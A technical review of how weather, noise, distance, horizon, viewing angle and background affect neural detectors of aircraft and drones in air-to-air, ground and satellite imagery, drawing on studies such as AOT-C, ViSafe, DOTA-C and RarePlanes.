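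The fog in the drone study was also unrealistic because Levy Birkental and colleagues did not measure distances, and their program made the fog thickest at the centre of the image, where the camera operators had kept the drone. When they spread the fog evenly, mAP fell only to 0.114 at the highest density, which is still a loss of four fifths. The simulated fog did not affect detection of small drones more than large ones, but real fog probably would, because drones that look small are usually farther away.

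Pouladi and colleagues used a second network to estimate distance, so that their artificial fog thickened with depth. They tested three sizes of YOLO11, a newer detector, again on small drones. In fog, recall fell much more sharply than precision. They also measured tracking accuracy on one video, where a perfect score is 1 and misses, false alarms and confused identities lower it. When trained on clear images, the smallest network scored 1.000 in clear air, 0.976 in light fog, 0.265 in moderate fog and zero in heavy fog. The next larger network scored 0.988 in moderate fog but also zero in heavy fog, where the most distant points keep less than 3 per cent of their contrast.

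Both drone studies found that fog mainly causes missed detections, while the narrow AVOIDDS network mostly produced false alarms over unfamiliar places. A safeguard against one of these failures may therefore do little against the other.

Rain can also do more damage than AOT-C suggests. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite earlier drone tests by Munir and colleagues, in which simulated torrential rain cut YOLOv5's mAP from 95.6 to 47.9 on a scale of 100. Heavy motion blur, which AOT-C does not include, cut it to 21.9. In *AegisBench* (2026), by contrast, three detectors lost at most 11 per cent of their recall in rain but all of it in low light. This evidence is indirect, because those detectors were looking for people.

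### How strong should artificial noise be?

Comparisons between corruptions depend on the strength researchers give each one. There is no natural way to match the second level of fog to the second level of noise. If the noise is much stronger than a real camera produces and the fog is thinner than real fog, noise will seem more damaging.

Raghavan, Rao and Sethu Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, compared artificial noise with the noise in real footage. Their images show drones and birds, most of them 8 to 16 pixels across. The weakest artificial noise in their benchmark has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, about 17 times their estimate of 0.3 levels for the noise already present in the unaltered colour images. That estimate is rough because their method can mistake fine detail for noise. They did not measure detector accuracy.

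Arsenos and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for AOT-C. Their results show that the detectors are fragile under noise, but not how often a camera on an aircraft would produce as much noise as in the tests. That depends on the light, because photon noise becomes ten times as large relative to the signal when the light falls to a hundredth of its original level. A noise level that is unrealistic at noon may therefore be realistic at dusk.

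### Airport towers and satellites

There is less evidence from ground cameras. *Deep4Air* tested its detector on simulated views of Changi Airport under seven combinations of weather and time of day, covering sun, rain, snow, fog, dusk and night. The version chosen for the airport system had an overall AP of 0.979. It did worst at night, and aircraft were easier to detect in rain than in snow.

The training set covered the same conditions, so these differences probably reflect how hard each condition is. A simulated night may lack the noise a real camera would add.

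*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 detectors on DOTA, a collection of overhead photographs with 15 classes of object, including planes and helicopters. Its DOTA-C benchmark applies 19 corruptions to these images at five severities. On average, the detectors kept 52 to 60 per cent of their AP on clean images. They kept only 27 to 35 per cent under noise, compared with 50 to 58 per cent under blur and 62 to 73 per cent in bad weather. The most damaging single corruption was zoom blur, which smears the image outwards from its centre.

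The second benchmark, DOTA-Cloudy, overlays clouds taken from Landsat 8 satellite images. The detectors kept 79 to 86 per cent of their AP on clean images. Detections outside the clouds hardly changed, but under the clouds confidence fell and false alarms increased. In the example images, clouds affected large objects such as planes less than they affected small vehicles. He and colleagues report AP only for all classes together, not for planes alone.

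These clouds may do less damage than real ones would. A Landsat pixel covers about 30 metres of ground, so each cloud picture is about 30 km wide. A detailed photograph of parked aircraft covers a much smaller area, and a real cloud would often hide all of it.

*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) also found that random noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered accuracy the most on DOTA images, while rain, snow and fog had less effect. The agreement with AOT-C suggests that sensitivity to noise is not limited to air-to-air images, but the results could also agree because all three benchmarks use strong noise.

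### Are one-stage detectors more robust?

Arsenos and colleagues conclude that one-stage detectors, especially the YOLO family, withstand corruption better than multi-stage ones. To allow for differences in performance on clean images, the next table shows how much of its clean AP each detector kept under corruption, calculated from the individual scores.

| Detector | Group in AOT-C | All seven corruptions | Low light | ISO noise |
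|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | one-stage | 81% | 76% | 50% |
| YOLOv8 | one-stage | 73% | 59% | 32% |
| YOLOX | one-stage | 66% | 55% | 29% |
| RetinaNet | one-stage | 60% | 53% | 14% |
| DiffusionDet | multi-stage | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | multi-stage | 61% | 40% | 16% |
| CenterNet2 | multi-stage | 56% | 38% | 16% |
| DETR | multi-stage | 50% | 38% | 11% |

The three YOLO detectors were the most robust. RetinaNet is also one-stage, but it kept about the same share of its AP as Faster R-CNN, a multi-stage detector. One-stage and multi-stage detectors separated cleanly only in low light, where every one-stage detector kept more than half its AP and every multi-stage detector kept 40 per cent or less.

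The researchers suggest that corruption degrades the regions proposed in the first stage, which gives the second stage poor input. That could explain the low-light scores, but not why RetinaNet, which has no second stage, did as badly as the multi-stage detectors under ISO noise. It also doesn't easily explain why DETR, which has no separate region-proposal step, kept the smallest share of its performance.

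Other differences between the detectors may matter more than the number of stages. Arsenos and colleagues followed each detector's own published training method, so training varied as well as the number of stages. A comparison by He and colleagues was better controlled, with the same type of backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) in ten of its 11 detectors. Those ten kept between 52 and 55 per cent of their AP, whether they had one stage or two. Giving one of the two-stage detectors a more modern backbone of similar size raised its share from 52 to 64 per cent. This suggests that the backbone can matter more than the number of stages, although the evidence is only indirect for air-to-air detection because it comes from overhead images of many kinds of object.

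Data augmentation is another possible explanation for YOLO's advantage, though Mosaic, which YOLO training usually includes, probably does not account for it alone. Mosaic combines four images into one, and when He and colleagues added it to two other detectors, AP on corrupted images fell by about a point. Mei and colleagues ranked YOLOv5 first under six of their seven kinds of noise, but it was also first on clean images, so the ranking does not separate robustness from general accuracy. In the real flights that Arsenos and colleagues recorded, CenterNet2 scored higher than any YOLO detector trained on the same clean images.

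Tests of newer detectors do not show a clear advantage for either YOLO or transformer designs. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLOv11 with RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR, on corrupted everyday photographs. The performance of all four declined similarly as the corruption grew stronger. DETR's poor result on AOT-C may therefore not apply to later transformer detectors, though this evidence is indirect. Newer YOLO versions are not necessarily more robust either. YOLOv5 kept more of its AP than YOLOv8 on AOT-C, and Levy Birkental and colleagues chose it for their fog study because it had outperformed later versions in bad weather.

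## Why do distance, the horizon and the camera's angle matter?

ViSafe is a camera-only collision-avoidance system for drones. In simulated encounters, it failed to keep a safe distance 10 per cent of the time when the intruder was above the horizon and 91 per cent of the time when it was below. The horizon matters because it separates aircraft seen against the sky from those seen against the ground. Distance and the lens determine how many pixels an aircraft fills, and the viewing angle changes its shape in the image.

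### How many pixels does an aircraft fill?

In the pinhole model of a camera, light from each end of an aircraft travels in a straight line through a single point and lands on a flat sensor. The aircraft and its image form two similar triangles, so

$$p = \frac{f\,L}{d}$$

where $p$ is the width of the image in pixels, $L$ is the real width of the aircraft, $d$ is its distance, and $f$ is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel. Doubling the distance halves the width in pixels and leaves a quarter of the area.

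Haze makes the loss steeper, because the aircraft also loses contrast with distance. The signal-to-noise ratio over the whole aircraft is proportional to its width in pixels multiplied by its remaining contrast:

$$\text{SNR} \propto \frac{f\,L}{d}\,e^{-\beta d}$$

When visibility is 10 km, an aircraft 2 km away appears half as wide as it would at 1 km and has 74 per cent of the contrast, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 37 per cent as high.

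Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, used the pinhole model to estimate how far away their system could track an intruder. ViSafe's detector is AirTrack, which they calculated needs about 14 pixels to track an aircraft with a probability of 95 per cent. With their cameras, this gives

$$d_{\max} = \frac{f}{14}\,L = 163.2\,L$$

Here $L$ is the intruder's frontal diagonal, the distance between opposite corners of a box drawn around its front view. The focal length must be about 2,285 pixels. The longest possible warning time is the range divided by the closing speed.

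| Intruder | Frontal diagonal | Reliable range | Closing speed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-rotor drone | 1.76 m | 287 m | 20 m/s | 14.4 s |
| Fixed-wing drone | 3.22 m | 525 m | 40 m/s | 13.1 s |
| Bell 407 helicopter | 4.27 m | 697 m | 60 m/s (invented) | 11.6 s |

The system has to confirm the track, choose a manoeuvre and complete it within this time. The image also grows slowly at first. The six-rotor drone spans 14 pixels with 14.4 seconds left, 28 pixels at 7.2 seconds and 56 pixels at 3.6 seconds.

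The 14-pixel limit is less general than it looks because it comes from a single measured range. Ghosh and colleagues found that AirTrack's tracking probability stayed above 95 per cent out to 700 metres on the AOT recordings, most of which show intruders above the horizon in good visibility. The formula scales that range to the size of other aircraft but doesn't account for haze, a cluttered background or an unusual shape. *LRDDv3*, a collection of 102,532 photographs of drones published in 2026, includes the range to the drone, so researchers could use it to measure how detection falls with distance instead of extrapolating.

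Whether a detection range of 700 metres is enough depends on how quickly the aircraft carrying the camera can turn. Under the ASTM F3442 standard for detect-and-avoid systems on drones, a drone flying at 60 knots needs a detection range of 703 metres if it can turn at 31.5 degrees a second, but 963 metres if it can turn at only 10.5 degrees a second.

### What changes with a different camera?

A longer lens increases the range but narrows the view. For an image $W$ pixels wide, the horizontal field of view is

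$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{W}{2f}$$

With a focal length $f$ of 2,285 pixels, an image 2,448 pixels wide covers 56 degrees. Doubling the focal length doubles the range at which an aircraft spans 14 pixels, but narrows the view to 30 degrees. Covering the same area of sky would then require about four times as many cameras, and the computer would have to process four times as many pixels. ViSafe already carries six cameras, and Kapoor and colleagues ran the detector on two of the streams at eight frames a second.

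A panoramic camera covers a wider view, but with fewer pixels per degree. For *A2A-UAV*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) flew one with 5,760 pixels around a full circle, or 16 per degree, compared with about 40 at the centre of a ViSafe image. If an aircraft still had to span at least 14 pixels to be tracked, this camera could track it only out to about 65 times the aircraft's size.

Software can discard resolution too. *Air-to-Air Visual Detection of Micro-UAVs* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested eight detectors on photographs of a drone taken from another drone. The photographs are 3,840 pixels wide, but the YOLOv3 detector's input was only 416 pixels wide. If the program shrinks the whole photograph to fit, a drone 100 pixels wide becomes about 11 pixels wide. RefineDet had the smallest input and the lowest AP, 69.5 out of 100. However, Faster R-CNN had the widest input and scored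 only 70.5, so input size alone does not explain the ranking.

A network trained at one scale may also fail at another. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, tested this by changing only the camera in simulated street scenes. Their network detected cars, so the evidence is indirect for aircraft. A network trained with one pixel size worked well when the pixels were half as wide and each car spanned twice as many, but did poorly when the pixels were larger and each car spanned fewer. This suggests that, for aircraft detection, switching to a wider lens or a sensor with larger pixels is riskier than switching to a longer lens or a sensor with smaller pixels.

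Some other camera settings also affected accuracy, even when the cars stayed the same size. On unprocessed greyscale images, networks trained and tested at the same bit depth scored an AP of 0.79, whether the camera recorded 8 bits per pixel (256 brightness levels) or 10 bits (1,024 levels). A network trained on 8-bit images scored only 0.62 on 10-bit ones, although these contain more information. Changing the gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the midtones, also lowered accuracy, but changing the sensor's colour filters made almost no difference.

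A new lens can also distort distance estimates. AirTrack estimates distance from the image, and a network that does this has to rely partly on apparent size. If it relied on size alone, its estimate would be

$$\hat d = d \times \frac{f_{\text{training}}}{f_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{L_{\text{assumed}}}{L_{\text{true}}}$$

Doubling the focal length without retraining would make an aircraft at 1,000 metres seem to be at 500. Misclassifying an aircraft can also distort the distance estimate. Aerospace Testing International's *Flight testing autonomous detect and avoid technology for drones* gives the example of Casia, a commercial detect-and-avoid system, which would estimate that a Boeing 737 was very close if it misclassified it as a light aircraft. A 737 has about three times the wingspan, so one at 3 km would seem to be at 1 km. That error might cause an unnecessary manoeuvre. The opposite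 error is more dangerous, because a small aircraft misclassified as a large one seems farther away than it is.

### Why the ground hides an aircraft

An intruder flying lower than the ownship generally appears below the horizon. With ViSafe's lens, an aircraft 50 metres lower and 2 km away is about 57 pixels below eye level. If neither aircraft climbs or descends, it is 229 pixels below when it is 500 metres away. A detector that works only against the sky can therefore miss a lower intruder throughout its approach.

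Clear sky varies little in brightness from one pixel to the next, but the ground contains roofs, roads, trees and shadows, some of them the same size as a distant aircraft. If $\Delta$ is the difference in brightness between the aircraft and its average surroundings, $\sigma_n$ is the camera noise and $\sigma_c$ is the variation in the background, then a rough measure of visibility is

$$\frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_c^2}}$$

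Suppose an aircraft is 12 grey levels darker than its surroundings and the noise is 2 levels. The ratio is 6 against a uniform sky but falls to about 1.2 against fields that vary by 10 levels. Averaging over more pixels reduces camera noise, but does little to reduce the variation caused by objects as large as the aircraft, such as a dark tree. The difference $\Delta$ may also be smaller against the ground, since a dark aircraft that stands out against bright sky can be about as dark as a wood or a ploughed field.

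Movement should help to distinguish an aircraft from a tree, but it is least useful when a collision is likely. Two aircraft on a straight collision course keep the same bearing from each other, so the intruder stays at the same point in the image and only grows. The ground directly ahead of the ownship also barely moves in the image, so a head-on intruder hardly shifts against it. The ground moves faster in the image away from the direction of flight. If the ownship flies at 60 metres a second with a camera pointing 30 degrees to one side, ground 3 km away moves by about 23 pixels a second in ViSafe's images.

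Older programs compared successive frames to find anything that moved against the background, so they could miss a head-on intruder. AirTrack uses appearance as well as movement, but Kapoor and colleagues report that it loses track of an intruder when the background changes quickly. *Airborne Visual Detection and Tracking of Cooperative UAVs Exploiting Deep Learning* warns of a similar problem when a target repeatedly crosses the horizon, because its background changes abruptly each time.

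AirTrack's second network, which rejects false alarms, also helped less below the horizon. It cut false alarms per image by about 90% above the horizon (from 0.0122 to 0.0012) and 85% below it (from 0.0175 to 0.0026). Recall was still much lower below the horizon.

*Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (James, Ford and Molloy, 2019) describes an early neural detector for this problem. The network labelled every pixel as aircraft or background, and the program reported a detection when aircraft pixels appeared in nearly the same place for a set number of successive frames. In four encounters with moving cars in view, it did not report the cars as aircraft, and it detected the aircraft at an average of 1,923 metres. The average was 1,972 metres in two tail chases, where the aircraft hardly moved against the ground, and 1,560 metres in the ten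 head-on encounters.

These ranges are long partly because the target was a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan. They are also somewhat optimistic, because an operator would have to set the required run of frames in advance. James and colleagues instead chose, for each group of recordings, the shortest run that produced no false alarms on those same recordings, which varied from 15 to 31 frames.

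### ViSafe above and below the horizon

ViSafe combines AirTrack's detections from several cameras and estimates the intruder's position and velocity. A controller then calculates a danger score,

$$h = c + d_{\text{safe}}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\,\dot d$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required separation, $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes, and $c$, $n$ and $k$ are positive constants. The score rises as the intruder gets closer or approaches faster. The controller requires $\dot h \le -\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is another positive constant. While the score is negative it may rise, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If it becomes positive, it must fall. Among the turns and speed changes that satisfy this rule, the controller chooses the one closest to the original flight plan.

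The mathematical guarantee of separation holds only if the controller always has the intruder's position. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a camera system cannot ensure this, since it can miss an aircraft and leave the controller with no position to act on.

They tested the system in a simulated copy of their test site, sending rendered images to the same computer that flies on the drone. Ten combinations of weather and time of day, three types of encounter (head-on, overtaking and crossing) and two intruder positions made 60 scenarios. They ran each 200 times, for 12,000 encounters. Without avoidance, the aircraft would have come within the set distance that counts as a near mid-air collision in every encounter. They also flew real drones against each other.

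| Intruder's position | Near mid-air collisions in simulation | Mean closest distance in simulation, without and with ViSafe | Near mid-air collisions in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 30.6 m and 50.9 m | 0 of 6 |
| Below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 28.6 m and 30.5 m | 4 of 6 |

In simulation, ViSafe added less than 2 metres to the average separation below the horizon, so it was usually almost no help there. The real flights are few, but they also suggest that it performs worse below the horizon. All four failures were among the six flights below the horizon, a result that would have only a 3 per cent chance of occurring if the horizon made no difference. In five further flights, two of them head-on at a closing speed of 144 km/h, the drones maintained their separation.

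Kapoor and colleagues also conclude that ViSafe is robust to weather and lighting. Their main evidence is that, in all ten simulated conditions, the aircraft approached each other more slowly on average with ViSafe than without it. But a slower approach can still end in a collision. They acknowledge that detection and tracking failures raised the risk in some weather, but do not publish the number of near mid-air collisions for each condition.

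The totals don't rule out a serious weakness in one weather condition. Above the horizon, ViSafe had 600 encounters in each of ten conditions and failed in 605 overall, the published 10 per cent. It may have failed about 60 times in every condition, or every time in one and almost never in the other nine. Below the horizon, it failed so often that weather could not have made the result much worse.

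Like AirTrack's own scores, these results do not show whether scarce training examples or cluttered ground matters more. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the problem to misleading cues in the training data.

### Head-on, banking or from below

The $L$ in the pinhole formula depends on which side of the aircraft faces the camera. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, approaching head-on at 1 km, spans about 25 pixels in ViSafe's images. But its wings are about 20 cm thick, or half a pixel, so each wing pixel mixes aircraft with background and loses about half its contrast. The box around the aircraft is wide, but most of it is background. A helicopter's body fills more of its box, which is another reason to doubt that 14 pixels would be enough for every type of aircraft.

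Banking can make an aircraft much easier to detect. From the side, a wing of area $S$ at bank angle $\phi$ shows an area of about $S\sin\phi$. A 16-square-metre wing banked at 30 degrees shows 8 square metres, or about 42 pixels at 1 km. From directly ahead, banking only rotates the thin outline. From below, the whole wing is visible, usually against the sky.

A network trained on aircraft seen from one angle may not recognise them from another. James and colleagues trained their detector only on head-on encounters. When a second aircraft crossed the scene, the network recognised it intermittently, but never in enough successive frames to report it. They suggest that the training data may be the cause, though a single aircraft is too little evidence to confirm this.

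Detectors have few real recordings of collision courses to learn from, because flying crewed aircraft head-on at each other is dangerous. According to Aerospace Testing International, Casia's developer tests head-on encounters only in simulation and keeps the aircraft at different heights in its other tests. James and colleagues kept their two aircraft more than 60 metres apart vertically.

The ownship's attitude also affects where the horizon appears in the image. Pitching the nose up by 10 degrees moves the horizon about 400 pixels down in a ViSafe image. AirTrack lines up successive frames using a fixed area at the bottom centre of the image, because the ground there has more detail than the sky. When the nose rises, more of that area is sky, leaving less detail for aligning the frames.

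Ground cameras usually film aircraft from below against the sky, while an airborne camera can also look down on them against buildings and fields. Liang and colleagues argue that, because of this difference, detectors trained on ground footage do not transfer directly to airborne cameras. Researchers could measure the effect of viewpoint with the photographs that Zheng and colleagues collected, which are split almost evenly between front, top and bottom views and cover sky, urban, field and mountain backgrounds.

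### Looking down from a satellite

The pinhole formula also gives the ground sampling distance. For a camera at height $H$ pointing straight down, one pixel covers $H/f$ of ground. If the camera tilts by an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the ground is farther away and slopes away from the camera. Over flat ground, each pixel then covers

$$\frac{H}{f\cos\theta} \quad \text{across the tilt and} \quad \frac{H}{f\cos^2\theta} \quad \text{along it.}$$

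At 54 degrees, these distances are 1.7 and 2.9 times as large as they are directly below the satellite, and the Earth's curvature increases them further.

*SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues) measured how the camera's tilt affects the detection of buildings, so its evidence about aircraft is indirect. A satellite photographed the same part of Atlanta from 27 angles within five minutes, which kept the season, weather and position of the sun nearly constant. The ground sampling distance rose from 0.46 metres at 7.8 degrees from the vertical to 1.67 metres at 54 degrees, which would shrink a 40-metre airliner from 87 pixels to 24.

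The table gives the F1 scores of TernausNet, a network that marks the outlines of buildings.

| Test images | Trained on all angles | Trained on near-vertical views only | Trained on the tested range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° from vertical | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 40° or more | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The score of the network trained on near-vertical views fell from 0.59 to 0.04 on the most slanted views. Training on slanted views raised it to 0.27. The unfamiliar angle therefore explains some of the failure, but the slanted images were harder even for a network trained on them.

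Weir and colleagues attribute most of the decline to viewing angle and light rather than coarser pixels. When they reduced all the images to 1.67 metres per pixel and retrained the network, its average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41. Cameras facing north recorded sunlit walls, while those facing south recorded shadows. Networks trained on north-facing views did particularly badly on south-facing ones.

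Some of this difficulty is specific to buildings. When the camera is tilted by an angle $\theta$ from vertical, a point at height $h$ appears shifted along the ground by $h\tan\theta$. At 54 degrees, a 10-metre roof shifts by 14 metres. The network had to correct for this shift because its predictions were scored against each building's outline at ground level. The top of a light aircraft's cabin, about 2 metres up, would shift by less than 3 metres. Tilt may therefore affect the detection of parked aircraft less, unless a hangar or terminal hides them.

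*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) reports a similar pattern for objects on the ground photographed from drones. Detectors were more accurate when the camera pointed straight down than when it pointed 30 degrees below the horizontal, and accuracy generally fell as the drone climbed.

Even in images taken from directly overhead, parked aircraft can point in any direction. An upright box around a diagonal aircraft can include a lot of tarmac and neighbouring objects. Kwasniewska, Chougule and colleagues therefore trained detectors to predict the aircraft's orientation as well as its position (*AI-Based Rotation Aware Detection of Aircraft and Identification of Key Features*, 2022).

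## Does the network recognise the aircraft or its surroundings?

Parked aircraft usually stand on tarmac or concrete, so a detector can learn to treat the ground as evidence of an aircraft. Such a detector may do badly at an airfield where the ground looks different. One satellite-image detector scored 43 per cent higher at airfields that appeared in its training images than at new ones. Familiar ground is one of several possible reasons.

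### How the ground becomes a cue

Training lowers the network's average loss, which doesn't depend on whether the evidence comes from a wing or the concrete beneath it. Any feature that appears with aircraft in the training images, such as the colour of the sky, can therefore affect the score. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows, which tend to appear on green pasture, so a network may predict "cow" mainly from the pasture. IQT Labs' *Synthesizing Robustness*, a project on satellite images of aircraft, warns of the same problem with shadows and grass textures.

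Here is an example with invented numbers. A network has to tell parked aircraft from an equal number of other objects, such as trucks and sheds. The images are blurred, so 80 per cent of the aircraft and 20 per cent of the other objects have an outline like an aircraft's. At the training airports, 90 per cent of the aircraft stand on pale concrete, but only 10 per cent of the other objects do. If outline and ground vary independently within each group, the odds that an object is an aircraft are

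$$\frac{P(\text{outline}\mid\text{aircraft})}{P(\text{outline}\mid\text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{ground}\mid\text{aircraft})}{P(\text{ground}\mid\text{other})}$$

An aircraft-like outline multiplies the odds that an object is an aircraft by 4, and any other outline divides them by 4. Concrete under the object multiplies the odds by 9, and any other surface divides them by 9. Because the surface always changes the odds more than the outline does, the most accurate rule at these airports is to report every object on concrete as an aircraft, and no others. At a new airport, 40 per cent of the aircraft and 50 per cent of the other objects stand on concrete.

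| Rule | Correct at the training airports | Correct at the new airport |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 80% | 80% |
| Outline and ground, weighted as in training | 90% | 45% |

Testing on new photographs of the training airports would not reveal the fault, because the rule that fails elsewhere would score 90 per cent on them, against 80 for the alternative. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports a similar effect in radar images of military vehicles, where overfitting to the background hardly lowered the test score because the training and test backgrounds were alike.

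If sharper images made the outline right 95 per cent of the time, it would multiply or divide the odds by 19 and outweigh the evidence from the ground. Misleading backgrounds should therefore do the most harm when the aircraft is small, blurred or hazy. They may also explain some of the false alarms that the narrow AVOIDDS network raised over unfamiliar ground in clear weather.

### Familiar and unfamiliar airfields

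*Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, written by Van Etten for the IQT Labs project, compares a detector's scores at familiar and new airfields. The test set, drawn from the RarePlanes collection, has 164 satellite scenes of 75 locations. Thirty of these locations (47 scenes) also appear in the training set, photographed on different days. The other 45 (117 scenes) were new to the network.

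The detector had to label each aircraft as one of 14 Russian and Chinese military types or as "other". In *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1*, Van Etten averages the F1 scores for these 15 classes, counting a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5. The best network, trained on real and simulated images, scored 0.44 overall. The 43 per cent gap is relative, so a score of 0.40 at new airfields, for example, would correspond to 0.57 at familiar ones. Van Etten puts the difference at 3.5 standard errors.

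This score depends heavily on identifying the aircraft type correctly. Van Etten reports that the network was good at finding aircraft but much worse at identifying them. If the network places a box well but gives it the wrong label, the error counts as a miss for the true type and a false alarm for the predicted type. A detector with the single class "aircraft" might therefore show a much smaller gap.

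Most aircraft types scored only slightly higher at familiar airfields, but some, such as the Xian H-6, a Chinese bomber, scored much higher. The average weights every type equally, however rare, so a few types could account for most of the 43 per cent.

Different airfields also have different aircraft. Averaging by type corrects for some of this, but the score for one type still depends on which other types are parked there. For instance, the network often labelled Su-27 fighters as MiG-31s, so the MiG-31 score will tend to be lower wherever there are Su-27s. The "other" class combines 85 types, and the new airfields may have had some that the network had never seen. At familiar airfields, the same individual aircraft may have been parked in the same place on both days, in which case the network could have recognised the aircraft rather than the ground.

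Van Etten also deliberately made some aircraft types rare in training by putting most of their images in the test set. The network trained on only six real MiG-29s. If these came from one or two airfields, it had little chance to learn how the type looks elsewhere.

The photographs also differ. In *RarePlanes* (2020), the sun's height ranges from 11 to 79 degrees above the horizon, and 9 per cent of the scenes contain snow. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists resolution, lighting, camera angle and vehicle type among the things that change from one region to another. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing overhead benchmarks, including RarePlanes, cannot separate the effects of such differences.

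Not every detector does worse in new places. *Measuring economic activity from space* (2021) describes a network that finds flying aeroplanes in satellite images. A similar share of its detections were false in areas it had trained on and in new areas with a similar setup. This may be partly because the network did not have to identify aircraft types.

### Hiding the aircraft or the background

A more direct test is to blank out part of the image and measure the change in accuracy. In *What Happens Without Background?* (2024), Wang, Hou and colleagues trained four networks to identify 100 aircraft models from photographs, then removed the background from the test images. Accuracy fell from 90.4–92.8 per cent to 87.0–88.5 per cent, so the networks could still identify most aircraft without any surroundings.

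Even this small loss may overstate how much the networks relied on the background, because a cut-out aircraft on a blank field is an unfamiliar kind of image. Wang and colleagues also trained networks only on cut-outs, which gave them no background cues to learn. These networks lost 2.9 points on average when the backgrounds were restored, while the ordinary networks lost 4.5 points when the backgrounds were removed. Much of the 4.5-point loss could therefore come from the change in the kind of image. The evidence is also indirect for detectors, because the networks in this study only had to name an aircraft, not find it.

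In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) avoided the problem of unfamiliar blank areas by training a separate network on each kind of masked image. The networks trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. They had to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images, where random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. Because the vehicles were not aircraft, this evidence is indirect too.

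| Visible part of the image | Accuracy in training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the position of the mask | 6.9% | 5.2% |

In familiar scenes, a network shown only the background identified three quarters of the vehicles. The background therefore contains identifying information, but a network that also sees the vehicle may not use it. The results from new scenes are better evidence that networks rely on the background, because hiding most of it raised accuracy by 8 points.

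Accuracy in new scenes was still very low with the mask, so the background explains only part of the failure. However, the mask did not remove all of the background. The visible square is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box is about 45, so roughly two thirds of the square is surrounding ground.

In a separate test on familiar scenes, Shaya compared this network with SARATR-X, which had already trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the whole image visible, as in an ordinary test, they scored almost the same, at 90.8 and 91.3 per cent. With the vehicle hidden, they scored 63.3 and 67.5 per cent, which widened the gap from 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

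### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Researchers can also replace the background instead of hiding it. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of everyday photographs and pasted each onto 30 backgrounds, ranging from scenes where the object is rare to ones where it is common. They tested five detectors, including Faster R-CNN, RF-DETR and YOLO26. Misses rose by 90 to 227 per cent, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61 per cent. A rise of 227 per cent would take a detector from 5 misses per hundred objects to about 16. The main test did not include aeroplanes.

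Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. In the least likely scenes, the share of objects with a well-placed box at any confidence fell by 22.5 per cent, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only about 3 per cent.

Pasting can also leave hard edges, mismatched light or an object of impossible size, and a detector may react to these instead of the new scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending the object into the background and found the same pattern with each. They also sorted unaltered photographs by how common the object was in that kind of scene. Detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. Pasting cannot explain that difference, though objects in unusual places might also be smaller or partly hidden. Detectors also missed 8 to 23 per cent more objects in the most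 typical fifth than in the middle fifth, so an unusual setting is not the only reason they miss objects.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested networks on pictures of birds moved to new backgrounds. Moving a bird to a different type of scene changed the networks' scores 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as moving it to another picture of the same type of scene. The same-type move is a useful control because, without it, researchers could mistake the effect of any new background for an effect of the type of scene.

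An aerial seal detector was much less sensitive to surroundings. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers pasted 44 seals into 15 settings, including offices and cities, and the detector missed only 42 of the 660 copies. It missed none or almost none in offices and cities but 32 per cent on beaches, which suggests that sand and similar textures hid the seals. The test used only seals that the detector had already found with enough confidence, so it may overstate the detector's robustness.

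An aircraft's shadow also makes it harder to test a network by pasting the aircraft into a new scene. If the shadow is left out, the test changes the aircraft's appearance as well as its surroundings. If it is included, it has to match the sun in the new scene. A flight simulator avoids pasting because it can render the same aircraft in the same position over different ground.

### Which pixels drove the decision?

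A pixel-attribution map colours an image according to how much each part affected the network's output. Grad-CAM, a common method, works from a late feature map, which has many channels that each respond to a different pattern. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the program calculates how much a small change in each channel would alter the score $s$, averages this over all $n$ positions to get a weight, and adds up the weighted channels:

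$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{k,i}}, \qquad M_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}\Big)$$

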